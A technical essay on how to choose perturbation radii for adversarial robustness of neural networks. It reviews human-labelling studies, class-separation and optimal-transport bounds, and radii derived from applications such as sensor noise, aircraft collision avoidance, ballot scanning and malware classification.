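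Even after this correction, the standard radius of 0.3 is too large for some digits. The algorithm probably missed some possible changes, since at 0.4 the handmade changes succeeded more than twice as often as the algorithm's. At 0.3, the handmade changes altered the correct label of 13 of 50 digits, so the standard radius is large enough to do this for roughly a quarter of MNIST digits.

Tramèr and colleagues next gave the successful images to several networks. A network that Mądry and colleagues had trained at a radius of 0.3 recognised the new digit in none of the images altered by 0.3, while an undefended network recognised it in 33%. The comparison used only 21 images, and its result depends on the choice of undefended network, since the one that Jacobsen and colleagues used also recognised none.

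Better evidence comes from networks of the same design that Tramèr and colleagues trained at radii from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training radius, the less often the network agreed with people about the altered digits, and even the network trained at 0.1 agreed with them less often than an undefended one. At a radius of 0.3, the network trained at 0.2 was only 6% accurate under ordinary attacks, and it was also more likely than an undefended network to miss a real change of digit.

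### How a correct proof can guarantee wrong answers

The developers of one of the networks had proved that, for at least 87% of the MNIST test images, it gives the right label to the original and the same label to every image within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on all 100 images that their algorithm had altered by up to 0.4, including the unsuccessful ones. It gave 96% of them the original label, but its labels matched people's on only 63%. On the 50 handmade images, its labels matched people's on 12%.

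The proof is valid. It shows that C(x′) = y for every x′ in the ball, where y is the label of the unaltered digit. It does not address the assumption that y is still the correct label for x′, and that assumption is false for many of these images.

Any other network that ignored the changes would also score low. People relabelled 37% of the algorithm's images and 88% of the handmade ones, so such a network would agree with them on 63% and 12% respectively. If the 50 handmade digits are typical, at least 75% of test digits (87% + 88% − 100%) have both a certificate at 0.4 and an altered version within 0.4 that the network is guaranteed to misread.

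Jacobsen and colleagues explain how such a network can do well on ordinary digits, using the example of a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Almost all MNIST pixels are already close to one or the other, so rounding barely reduces accuracy, and it removes most changes smaller than 0.5. But if someone adds strokes to a 1 in a grey just below the threshold, a person may see a 4 while the classifier still receives a 1. The test set contains no digits with such strokes, so test accuracy does not reveal the problem.

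Tramèr and colleagues make the same point with a simple mathematical model. Each input has a feature a, equal to +1/2 or −1/2, whose sign is the correct label. It also has a feature b, equal to +1 or −1, which is almost unrelated to the label in general but nearly always matches it in the curated dataset. A classifier that looks only at b is nearly perfect on that dataset, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its answer. But a change slightly larger than 1/2 can reverse the sign of a, which changes the correct label. At a radius of 0.99, the classifier therefore has high robust accuracy even though every input has a perturbation within that radius that makes it wrong.

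They suggest that MNIST has features like b. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this dataset and survives changes of 0.4, but it would be a poor way to recognise an 8 elsewhere. Training on rotated and shifted digits as well should make such shortcuts less useful. This training brought the networks closer to human judgement, though those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended one.

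### Photographs at the usual radii

The MNIST results are not evidence of whether people change their minds at 8/255, because the radii were 0.3 and 0.4, or about 77/255 and 102/255. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018), an early study of photographs, also used a larger radius, altering CIFAR-10 images by up to 0.1, or about 25/255. One group of people labelled the original images with 91% accuracy. Accuracy was 79% in a second group, who saw versions altered to fool a network while still resembling the originals, and 36% in a third, who saw versions altered to fool the network while resembling the originals as little as possible. In a similar experiment with an ℓ2 radius of 6, twelve times the usual 0.5, accuracy fell from 93% on the originals to 57% on the images made to mislead people.

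Some of these errors were probably guesses. In the ℓ∞ experiment, people's average confidence fell from 4.45 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, which suggests that many of the images had become hard to read but had not clearly turned into something else. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller radii might not fool people.

The most direct evidence at 8/255 comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the network. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave it the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 images were invalid.

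For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. An altered picture of a horse, for instance, might look like a dog. These images, about 284 of the 10,000 in the test set, are the best evidence that ε*(x) can be 8/255 or less. Most of the other invalid images do not meet the definition because people could not identify them.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46% on the whole attacked test set, assuming they would correctly label all 7,371 images the network got right. The attack would not be the cause of all the remaining errors. The three colleagues who labeled the 2,629 difficult images averaged about 64%, which was 25% below their accuracy on the unaltered versions. That accuracy must therefore have been below 90%, so some of the images were hard to read before the attack. Three colleagues are also a small and unusual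 sample of people.

The study could also have missed some changes of class. AutoAttack searches for perturbations that fool the network, and nobody checked the 7,371 images on which it failed. An attack designed to mislead people might change the class of more of the images without exceeding 8/255.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, gives two further examples at 8/255. Attacks on a classifier that examines each image at several resolutions changed its answer from house to road and from sea to mountain. When Fort showed the altered images to a lecture audience with a short list of possible classes, the audience overwhelmingly chose the same wrong answers as the classifier. This is much weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10 study, because it involves two selected images and Fort reports no vote counts. The short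 list also matters, because in the experiments in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, agreement between people and networks depended on the answer choices and on which images the researchers selected, and fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled for such factors.

### Why robust networks find changes that people notice

The changes that fool a robust network are easier to see, and they often add features that people also use to recognise objects, whereas patterns that mean nothing to people can fool an ordinary network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this with ImageNet photographs and people recruited online. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second, then chose among nine animal categories.

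Perturbations guided by an ordinary network hardly ever changed people's answers, even at an ℓ2 radius of 30. With perturbations guided by a network trained to be robust at an ℓ2 radius of 3, about 90% of answers at radius 30 differed from the original category. When the researchers chose the new category in advance, people picked it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Showing the images for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference to how often people's answers differed from the original category.

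An ℓ2 change of 30 is large by the standards of robustness research, though it is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which Gaziv and colleagues put at about 130. Perturbations made with the most effective network had to reach a radius of about 9 before people chose the intended category more than 10% of the time. Changing every value in such an image by 4/255, the usual ImageNet radius, gives an ℓ2 length of 6.1, so most photographs probably keep their category at that radius. A few could still change category without much effect on an average over many images.

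People can also respond to much smaller changes without changing the label. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph was of an omelette. One version had been altered so that networks would classify it as a cat, and the other so that they would classify it as something else. With changes of only 2/255, people picked the version predicted by the networks 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the images picked it 85.3% of the time.

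This result shows a slight bias rather than a change of label. People made few errors, even at 16/255, when they only had to name what was in a single image. But the study tested particular attacks, and Gaziv and colleagues found that the effect on people depends heavily on the network that guides the attack, so some other change of 16/255 might have misled them.

### Rare changes of label and worst-case claims

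Nearly all perturbations of the usual size leave the correct label unchanged. Random noise almost never turns one object into another, and at 8/255 even a strong attack clearly changed the correct class of only about 3% of CIFAR-10 images. This is a good defence of the usual radii if the claim is that a network will probably cope with random noise, and such a claim could reasonably use a larger radius.

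But local robustness covers the whole ball, so a single image with a different correct label makes the requirement wrong for x, however rare such images are. What matters is therefore the share of test images that have any class-changing perturbation within the radius, not the share of perturbations that change the class. It limits the score that a network could get if it always agreed with the oracle:

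RA(ε) ≤ share of test images with ε*(x) > ε

A network can exceed this limit only by ignoring real changes of class. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the limit is about 74%, based on the handmade digits. Using only the 14 digits in 100 that Jacobsen and colleagues counted under the 70% rule raises it to 86%. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 89% accuracy under attack at that radius, which is more than a perfect digit classifier could score by either estimate. The samples are small, but they suggest that higher scores on this benchmark no longer mean better digit recognition.

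On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, by contrast, the limit on robust accuracy is about 97% if we count only the clear changes of class that Bartoldson and colleagues found, and 93% if we count all their invalid images. Their network scored 74%, and 1,902 of its 2,629 errors were on images that people could still recognize. Since most of the errors are real failures, the benchmark is still useful, although 100% is the wrong target.

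Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the test set, which raises their network's score to 79.49%. This makes the score easier to compare with human performance, but the list of images to remove comes from attacks on one network, and attacks on another network could make different images invalid. Sharif and colleagues consider giving each image its own radius, which fits the finding by Jacobsen and colleagues that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others. Setting these radii for a whole dataset would require a reliable automatic method or a person to judge every image.

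## Radii estimated from the distance between classes

A computer can measure how far apart the classes are in a dataset that people have already labelled, which is much faster than asking people to judge every altered image. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this distance to find out whether a network has to give up accuracy to become robust. They concluded that it does not, because images of different classes are much further apart than the usual radii.

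### Why separated classes allow a perfect classifier

Yang and colleagues call data r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. (This r is a property of the data, unlike the maximum safe radius r(x), which describes a network.) They prove that for r-separated data, some classifier assigns the correct label to every example and the same label to all points within distance r of that example.

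Let Dⱼ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest example of class j. The classifier calculates Dⱼ(x)/r for every class and picks the class with the smallest result. For an example x of class y, the proof has three steps:

1. At x, the result for y is 0, because x is itself an example of y. The result for every other class is at least 2, because the classes are r-separated.
2. By the triangle inequality, moving from x to x′ changes the distance to any class by at most d(x, x′). Within distance r of x, each result therefore changes by at most 1.
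3. At x′, the result for y is then at most 1 and every other result is at least 1, so no other class beats y.

A tie is possible only at a distance of exactly r, so none can occur within a smaller radius. The second step gives each result a Lipschitz constant of 1/r, so this is a simple Lipschitz certificate.

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an image the label of the closest training example. Lassance, Gripon and colleagues (2019) had already shown something similar for these classifiers in *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures*: the label does not change when a training example is perturbed by less than half the smallest distance between classes.

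### The measured distances

Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. They did this for MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (nine classes drawn from ImageNet).

| Dataset | Smallest distance | Half of it | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.3 |
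| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

The theorem allows only half the distance, which is still more than the usual radius in every row. Yang and colleagues describe the separation as 3 to 7 times the typical radius (36 times on Restricted ImageNet), but that compares the radius with the full distance, so it overstates the margin. On SVHN, half the distance is only 1.5 times the radius. For MNIST, they took 0.1 as the typical radius. At the more common 0.3, half the distance is only 1.2 times the radius.

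The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images. Two of them are identical but labelled 1 and 5, so the smallest distance between classes in the full dataset is zero. Restricted ImageNet has three such pairs, each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and Yang and colleagues excluded these along with two very noisy images. Removing obvious errors is reasonable, but a handful of images can determine the smallest distance. Lassance and colleagues found that the number of pairs from different classes falls very fast as the distance shrinks, and is negligible at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3.

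### Why half the distance may still be too large

On MNIST, half the smallest distance between classes is 0.369. Yet when one of Tramèr's colleagues altered 50 digits by hand within a radius of 0.3, people gave 13 of them a new label. The theorem still holds, because it covers only the examples in the dataset. If we added one of these 13 digits to the dataset with its new label, the smallest distance would fall to 0.3 or less, and half of it to 0.15 or less.

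The distance from x to the nearest image of another class in a dataset is only an upper limit on the class-changing distance ε*(x), because much closer images with a different correct label may exist that nobody has photographed or drawn. Collecting more images can lower this distance but never raise it, so a large distance in a finite dataset never proves that a radius is safe.

CIFAR-10 has the same problem. Half its smallest distance is 27/255, but a few of its images can clearly change class at 8/255.

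Yang and colleagues also assigned the CIFAR-10 labels at random, and the result is even stronger evidence that separation does not imply safety. The smallest distance between training images with different labels was still 0.125. Half of that is about 16/255, twice the usual radius of 8/255. The theorem therefore guarantees that a classifier can fit the random labels perfectly and be robust at 8/255, although it would have to memorise every image to do so.

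They concluded instead from this test that real classes are better separated than random ones. The smallest distance between classes is larger with the real labels, but the average is almost the same. The mean distance from a CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest training image with a different label was 0.479 with the real labels and 0.475 with random ones. About nine-tenths of the training images have a different random label from any given test image, so 0.475 is close to the mean distance to the nearest training image of any class. A typical CIFAR-10 image is therefore about as close to the nearest image of a different class as it is to the nearest image of any class.

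Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy on the whole distribution, though they expect high accuracy on the test sets. To show that ordinary networks can represent a robust classifier for these images, they trained one with access to the CIFAR-10 test images, and it kept 99.99% accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.031. The best network in their comparison that used only the training images reached 52% under a similar attack.

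### A tighter limit from averages of images

Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, argue that half the smallest distance can overstate the usable radius even on the training data. They calculate a different limit, R*, using ℓ2 distance. For an image x with n values, they:

1. find the n nearest images of another class;
2. consider every weighted average of those images, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1;
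3. find the average closest to x and measure its distance from x.

They repeat this for every image and every other class, and R* is the smallest distance they find. The table below includes Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey-scale pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Half the smallest ℓ2 distance | R* |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.788 | 0.255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.799 | 0.906 |
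| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 |

R* is the tighter limit on SVHN and CIFAR-10 but not on the other two datasets. The SVHN values are uncertain because another table in the same paper lists them as 1.003 and 0.525.

A radius of R* or more is too large if the averaged image shows the other class. If the image still shows the class of x, the radius may be fine, but the network needs a more complicated decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, 132 averages were closer to their original than half the smallest distance between classes, and most of them were blurs of the original with no recognisable object. Kienitz and colleagues treat training on such images as adding wrong labels. But a blur has no new correct label, so it does not count towards the class-changing distance. R* is therefore a reason to be cautious about radii above 0.578 on CIFAR-10, but it does not prove that they are wrong.

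Their training results were also mixed. They added 26,608 averaged images to the CIFAR-10 training set, each with its original image's label. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell, but accuracy on images with Gaussian noise rose from 52% to 60%.

The usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is just below R* for CIFAR-10. For ℓ∞, Kienitz and colleagues calculate that changing 340 values by 8/255 each gives a total change with ℓ2 length above 0.578. But a change of that length need not bring the image any closer to the blurred average, so the calculation does not show that the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 contains the blurred average.

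### Class separation as a guide to training

Half the smallest distance between classes might still be a useful training radius, even if it is a poor safety limit. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*. They used random noise, drawn uniformly within a chosen ℓ∞ radius, instead of attacks.

On a two-dimensional dataset of 4,674 points, half the smallest distance between classes was 0.004. A random forest did best when trained with noise of up to 0.007, almost twice that value, which cut its error on unaltered data from 0.47% to 0.22%. On CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance was 0.106, but accuracy on unaltered images was highest with training noise of 0.01. The highest accuracy at any level of test noise came from training at 0.02, less than a fifth of 0.106. Training at 0.106 lowered accuracy on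 unaltered images from 91.7% to 86.1%.

The small gain on CIFAR-10 was not statistically significant, and adversarial training might have a different optimal radius. Still, separation was a poor guide in both cases, since it was below the optimal radius for the two-dimensional data and above it for CIFAR-10. Siedel and colleagues suggest that the two-dimensional optimum was higher because most points are much further from the other class than the closest pair are from each other. For CIFAR-10, they suspect that robustness at such large radii is very hard to learn when images have thousands of values.

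They propose half the distance between classes mainly as a test radius, comparing a model's accuracy under random noise of that size with its ordinary accuracy. This radius is the same for every model. They recommend that developers who know which corruptions to expect in the application use those instead.

### Limits on robust accuracy from class overlap

The smallest distance between classes depends on a single pair of images, so counting how many images lie within 2ε of another class gives a more useful limit. If two images of different classes are that close, an attacker can turn both into the same image, such as the one halfway between them, and any classifier will get at least one of them wrong.

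Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turn this into a limit for two classes with N images each. They link every pair of images that are too close, then choose as many linked pairs as possible without using any image twice. If there are M such pairs, every classifier makes at least M errors on the 2N images:

RA(ε) ≤ 1 − M/(2N)

They also prove that some classifier reaches this limit. With this method, the duplicate SVHN image with two labels causes one error instead of reducing the allowed radius to zero. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) also uses matching to derive limits that apply to every classifier.

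Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the limit for 2,000 threes and 2,000 sevens from MNIST. In ℓ∞ distance, the unavoidable error was almost zero until the radius reached 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image grey. For two CIFAR-10 classes, it stayed at zero up to about 0.2, or 51/255. They suggest using the limit to decide whether a radius is big or small. A positive limit means that no classifier can be perfect at that radius. However, a radius can be too large even when the limit is zero, since people relabelled 88% of the handmade MNIST digits at 0.4.

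With more than two classes, the best possible accuracy depends on more than which pairs of perturbation balls overlap. Suppose three equally common images come from three different classes, and the balls of each pair overlap. If no image is in all three balls, a classifier can be right half the time by guessing between the two possible classes, but if all three balls share an image, the best it can do is a third. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, extend the method to such cases, though they found that overlaps among three or more balls made little difference at the radii people use.

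They compared the limits with the best certified networks on a public leaderboard. At an ℓ2 radius of 2, these networks had errors of 44% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, while the unavoidable error was zero on both. Part of this gap comes from a failure of training. On three CIFAR-10 classes, a standard robust training method could not get the error much below 60% even on the training data, at a radius where the unavoidable error was close to zero.

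Another part of the gap may come from the finite sample, which can hide overlap between the classes. If the same input sometimes belongs to one class and sometimes to another, every classifier has some unavoidable error even without an attacker, called the Bayes error. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) proves that requiring robustness increases this unavoidable error. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) explains that forcing a prediction to agree with its neighbours adds error.

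For example, suppose the inputs are single numbers, spread evenly from 0 to 1 for class A and from 1 to 2 for class B. A classifier that switches from A to B at 1 makes no errors on unperturbed inputs. At a radius of 0.1, a perturbation can make it misclassify any input between 0.9 and 1.1, which is 10% of the total, and no other classifier does better at that radius.

With many features, the effect can be much larger and harder to see in a sample. Bhagoji and colleagues give an exact formula for the lowest possible error under attack when two classes are normally distributed. Suppose one feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, 100 weaker features average +0.2 and −0.2, and every feature has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Without an attack, the best classifier combines all the features and has an error of 1.3%. An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2 can cancel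 the 100 weak features, which raises the lowest possible error to 21%.

Yet even a sample of millions of examples would almost certainly contain no two inputs from different classes within 0.4 of each other. The probability that two such inputs are this close on any one feature is below 0.23, so the probability that they are this close on all 101 features is below 10⁻⁶⁴. The separation theorem would then guarantee a perfect classifier at radius 0.2 for the sample, although none exists for the distribution.

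Yang and colleagues claim that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. They dismiss an earlier theoretical example of such a conflict because its classes are not separated, whereas those in image datasets are. But a separated dataset can come from overlapping classes, as in the bell-curve example, so their measurements do not settle whether the conflict is inherent in real images.

### A separate radius for each image

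The separation proof also applies to individual images. If the nearest example of another class is at distance D from x, the classifier in the proof correctly labels every point less than D/2 from x. For CIFAR-10 training images, D/2 averages 0.24, more than twice the 0.106 for the closest pair. Since 0.106 is already too large for some images, these individual radii would be even less suitable as requirements.

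Several training methods base each image's radius on the network instead. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024) describes two earlier ones. MMA uses the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify the image. IAAT starts with a large radius and adjusts it according to whether an attack succeeds. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, MMA did not improve robustness against strong attacks, and IAAT was less robust to a standard attack in its own published results.

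Fakorede and colleagues avoid the search for a radius by calculating it from the network's confidence:

εᵢ = exp(α · mᵢ) × 8/255

Here mᵢ is the probability the network gives to the correct class minus the highest probability it gives to any other class, and α controls how much the radii vary. With α = 0.5, an image with mᵢ = 0.8 gets a radius of about 12/255, and a misclassified image with mᵢ = −0.8 gets about 5/255. They report that setting radii this way improved three existing training methods against various attacks.

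Giving difficult images a smaller radius may help a network learn, but it would be a bad way to set a robustness requirement. A photograph that is clear to people can still be difficult for the network, and this formula would then set the smallest radius where the network performs worst.

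## Radii set from knowledge of the application

A thermometer accurate to half a degree can't distinguish 20.0 °C from 20.3 °C. A network that takes its reading as input should therefore not change its answer between those temperatures, unless the correct answer changes there. So we can set the radius to half a degree without examining the network or its training data.

### Why the distance comes before the size

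Four kinds of knowledge about the application can justify a radius: how inaccurate the sensor is, how far a physical quantity can drift before a different response is needed, what an attacker can change or has the resources to do, and which edits keep the meaning of the input. Each first affects which distance to use, then gives a value for the radius.

Suppose a network receives a speed that is accurate to 2 m/s and an angle that is accurate to 0.5 degrees. An ordinary ℓ∞ ball would allow the same numerical change to both, which makes no sense because they have different units. If tᵢ is the tolerance of input i, we can instead define

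d(x, x′) = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| / tᵢ

and set the radius to 1. The speed can then change by 2 m/s and the angle by 0.5 degrees.

Some restrictions can't be expressed as a distance, such as the rule that an altered program must still run. Dreossi and colleagues include these in their definition's constraint on which inputs are admissible. They also describe a way to measure changes to objects that a camera will see under varying conditions. It averages d(t(x), t(x′)), the distance between the two transformed inputs, over a set of possible transformations t, such as rotations or changes of lighting.

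### A camera with known noise

Suppose a camera takes 32 by 32 colour images and adds independent Gaussian noise to each of the 3,072 values, with a standard deviation of one grey level (1/255). We want an ℓ∞ radius that covers the noise in a whole image with probability 0.999.

1. If each value stays within the radius with probability p, all of them do so with probability p³⁰⁷². Setting this to 0.999 leaves each value a chance of about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ of exceeding the radius.
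2. A Gaussian variable is more than 5.1 standard deviations from its mean, in either direction, with that probability.
3. The radius is therefore about 5.1/255.

This radius covers a single image with probability 0.999. A camera that takes 30 images per second produces 108,000 per hour, and about 108 of them would fall outside the ball. Covering every image in an hour with probability 0.999 requires a radius of about 7.0/255. The required radius grows slowly with the number of images because large Gaussian deviations are rare.

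A network that gives the right answer throughout the 5.1/255 ball is right on at least 99.9% of noisy versions of the image. The converse is false, because the ball also contains changes that the noise would practically never produce. To see how much harder the worst case is, suppose the network's margin is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. The table shows how far the margin can fall, ignoring rounding and the limits at 0 and 255.

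| Changes the network must withstand | Largest fall in the margin | In standard deviations of the noise's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Camera noise, in 99.9% of images | 0.007 | 3.1 |
| Everything in an ℓ2 ball that contains 99.9% of noisy images (radius 0.226) | 0.125 | 58 |
| Everything in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 5.1/255 | 0.615 | 283 |

Most of the random noise cancels out in the sum, but an attack like the fast gradient sign method moves every value in the harmful direction. In this example, worst-case robustness requires a margin about 90 times as large as robustness to the noise does. The ℓ2 ball is a better fit, but it still requires almost 19 times the margin needed for the noise.

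A failure inside the ball is thus weak evidence that the camera's noise will cause errors. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) measures the risk from noise more directly, by fixing the noise's standard deviation and bounding the network's mean squared error at a chosen level of confidence. This approach is more suitable when there is no attacker, provided the noise model is right. A dead pixel, for example, can change a value by 255 grey levels, which independent Gaussian noise of one grey level would never do.

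Researchers often mention sensor noise as a reason to want robustness without deriving the distance or the radius from it. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives noisy sensors as one motivation for verification but adopts ℓ∞ distance because other verification research uses it.

Medical imaging has the same problem. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* uses an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 on scans and microscope images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, because this radius is common for image data. Training at this radius lowered balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, from 88.55% to 76.08% on tissue images and from 82.90% to 72.60% on retinal scans. But on test images altered by blur, noise, contrast changes and other corruptions, it raised balanced accuracy from 24.89% to 45.78% for tissue images and from 27.72%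 to 60.90% for retinal scans.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what happens in the clinic, and 4/255 is not based on any clinical measurement. A hospital could get a better radius by scanning the same patients twice and measuring how much the images differ. Those differences would include small movements as well as noise, so ℓ∞ distance would probably measure them poorly.

### Physical tolerances in aircraft collision avoidance

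ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It receives measurements of a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and recommends either no turn or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers first used a lookup table, which *Reluplex* (2017) puts at more than 2 GB, and then explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that a wrong recommendation could turn an aircraft towards the intruder.

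*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) tests an ACAS benchmark at a radius of 0.001. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. To judge the radius, we have to convert it into physical units. If each input is scaled so that its full range has length 1, then 0.001 allows an error of 0.36 degrees in an angle and 60 feet in a distance that ranges up to 60,000 feet. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 200 feet, the radius for that input would have to be more than three times as large, even if 0.001 is ample for the angles.

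The time and memory needed for verification also limit the radius. On a different benchmark in the same paper, the tool proved robustness at a radius of 0.001 wherever the network's confidence was at least 0.6. At 0.01, it ran out of time or memory for confidence thresholds of 0.8 and below. A published radius may therefore be small because of the tool's limits rather than the application's requirements.

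In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) derived radii for one ACAS Xu network from labelled data and then asked the network's developers which failures mattered. They divided about 2.7 million inputs into clusters, each with a single correct recommendation. They set each cluster's radius to the average distance of its members from the centre, rather than the maximum, because inputs near the edge might need a different recommendation.

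They ran a verifier on the 40 densest clusters, with a limit of 12 hours for each. It proved 18 clusters safe and found failures in six. The developers then required the intruder's heading and the two speeds to match those of nearby inputs that the network classified correctly. In effect, this set the radius to zero for three of the five input variables, so only distance and direction could vary. Under this condition, two of the six clusters had no failures left. Experts confirmed that the failures in the other four were genuine, but considered them unimportant borderline cases.

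The proofs for the 18 safe clusters cover only part of each cluster, as Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge. They formed the clusters using ℓ2 distance, but their verifier could handle only ℓ1. An ℓ1 ball fits inside the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, but in five dimensions it fills only about 5% of the volume.

Another way to handle different units is to make the tolerance proportional to the reading. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, illustrates local stability with a box around the input whose size is marked as 5% of the input. The network counts as stable if every output stays between a lower and an upper limit throughout the box. A percentage suits sensors whose errors grow with the quantity they measure, but it suits angles poorly because a reading of zero would get no tolerance.

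Where the inputs have a physical meaning, engineers can also specify a region of inputs instead of a radius. *Reluplex* describes checking that the ACAS Xu networks assign correct scores throughout chosen regions. A region might contain every encounter with a distant, slow intruder. A requirement stated this way is easier to explain to a pilot or regulator than a ball around each test input, but somebody has to know the correct recommendation for the whole region.

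When sensor errors are random, the probability of a wrong recommendation may matter more than the worst case. *Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* (2020) describes an analysis of ACAS Xu that bounds the probability of inconsistent decisions when white noise disturbs a sensor reading. In its own experiment, every input follows a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate for a real aircraft would need to use each sensor's measured error instead.

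### What an attacker can change or afford

An attack on scanned ballots shows how a threat can determine the radius. Many American voters fill in a small bubble next to a candidate's name, and a scanner detects which bubbles are marked. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma et al., 2025) considers an attacker who has compromised the company that prints the ballots. The attacker adds a pattern to a candidate's empty bubble so that a neural network classifies it as marked. Voters will see the ballot, so the pattern must be faint enough that the bubble still looks empty.

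Mahmood and colleagues use ℓ∞ distance because it is common in research on attacks. They judge changes below 8/255 to be unnoticeable on a screen and changes of 16/255 unnoticeable in print. The application motivates these limits, but the researchers set the numbers by their own judgement of sample images. Noise stands out on a flat area like a blank ballot bubble, but it measures only about 5 by 6 millimetres on paper. Showing printed ballots to voters would be a better way to find the limit.

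The same radius also has very different effects before and after printing. A laser printer imitates grey with black dots, and scanning adds noise, so much of the attacker's pattern is lost. The table gives the share of altered blank bubbles that three of the classifiers still read correctly.

| Classifier | 8/255, on screen | 8/255, printed | 16/255, on screen | 16/255, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
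| Support vector machine (a simple linear classifier) | 0% | 22.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Small convolutional network | 45% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| VGG-16 (a larger convolutional network) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Anyone choosing a radius for this application therefore has to specify whether it limits the file sent to the printer or the scanned image. The perfect scores after printing may also be too optimistic, because the attack did not account for the noise from printing and scanning, or for a second network that cleaned up the scanned images. A better attack could account for both.

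The application also affects how many failures are acceptable. Suppose 12% of ballots leave a race blank, and the leading candidate has 45% to the other's 43%. The attacker alters the trailing candidate's bubble on every ballot, and the scanner misreads 10% of these bubbles. The trailing candidate gains 1.2 percentage points from blank ballots. A ballot for the leader with a misread bubble appears to contain two votes. If 30% of the voters with such ballots submit them anyway, the leader loses 1.35 points. The trailing candidate wins by 44.2% to 43.65%, even though the classifier is right about 90% of the altered bubbles. Mahmood and colleagues reach the same conclusion with slightly different vote shares, which leave 7% of ballots unaccounted for.

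*Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) represents an Android app as a long list of features that are either present or absent, such as the permissions the app requests. The attacker may add at most 20 features and may not remove any, because removing one could stop the malware from working.

This is Hamming distance, except that changes can go in only one direction. An app with one more permission is at distance 1 from the original, but an attacker who starts from the altered app cannot remove that permission. The rule follows from the need to keep the malware working. The limit of 20 is harder to justify, because requesting another permission takes the attacker very little effort.

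When an attacker has to pay to change an input, the radius can be based on cost. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) argues that cost matters more than invisibility for data such as financial records. An attacker may be able to change the email address on a transaction for free but have to pay for a stolen card or an established account. The distance is then the total price of the changes. The radius can differ between inputs, since a fraudster who stands to gain $500 has no financial reason to spend $600. Prices change, so a radius in dollars needs regular revision.

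### Edits that keep the meaning

Edit distance is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. It can also be used to define Lipschitz constants for text. A single edit can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "the drug is not safe" becomes "the drug is now safe". A radius of one edit is therefore too large for some sentences unless a rule also limits which edits are allowed.

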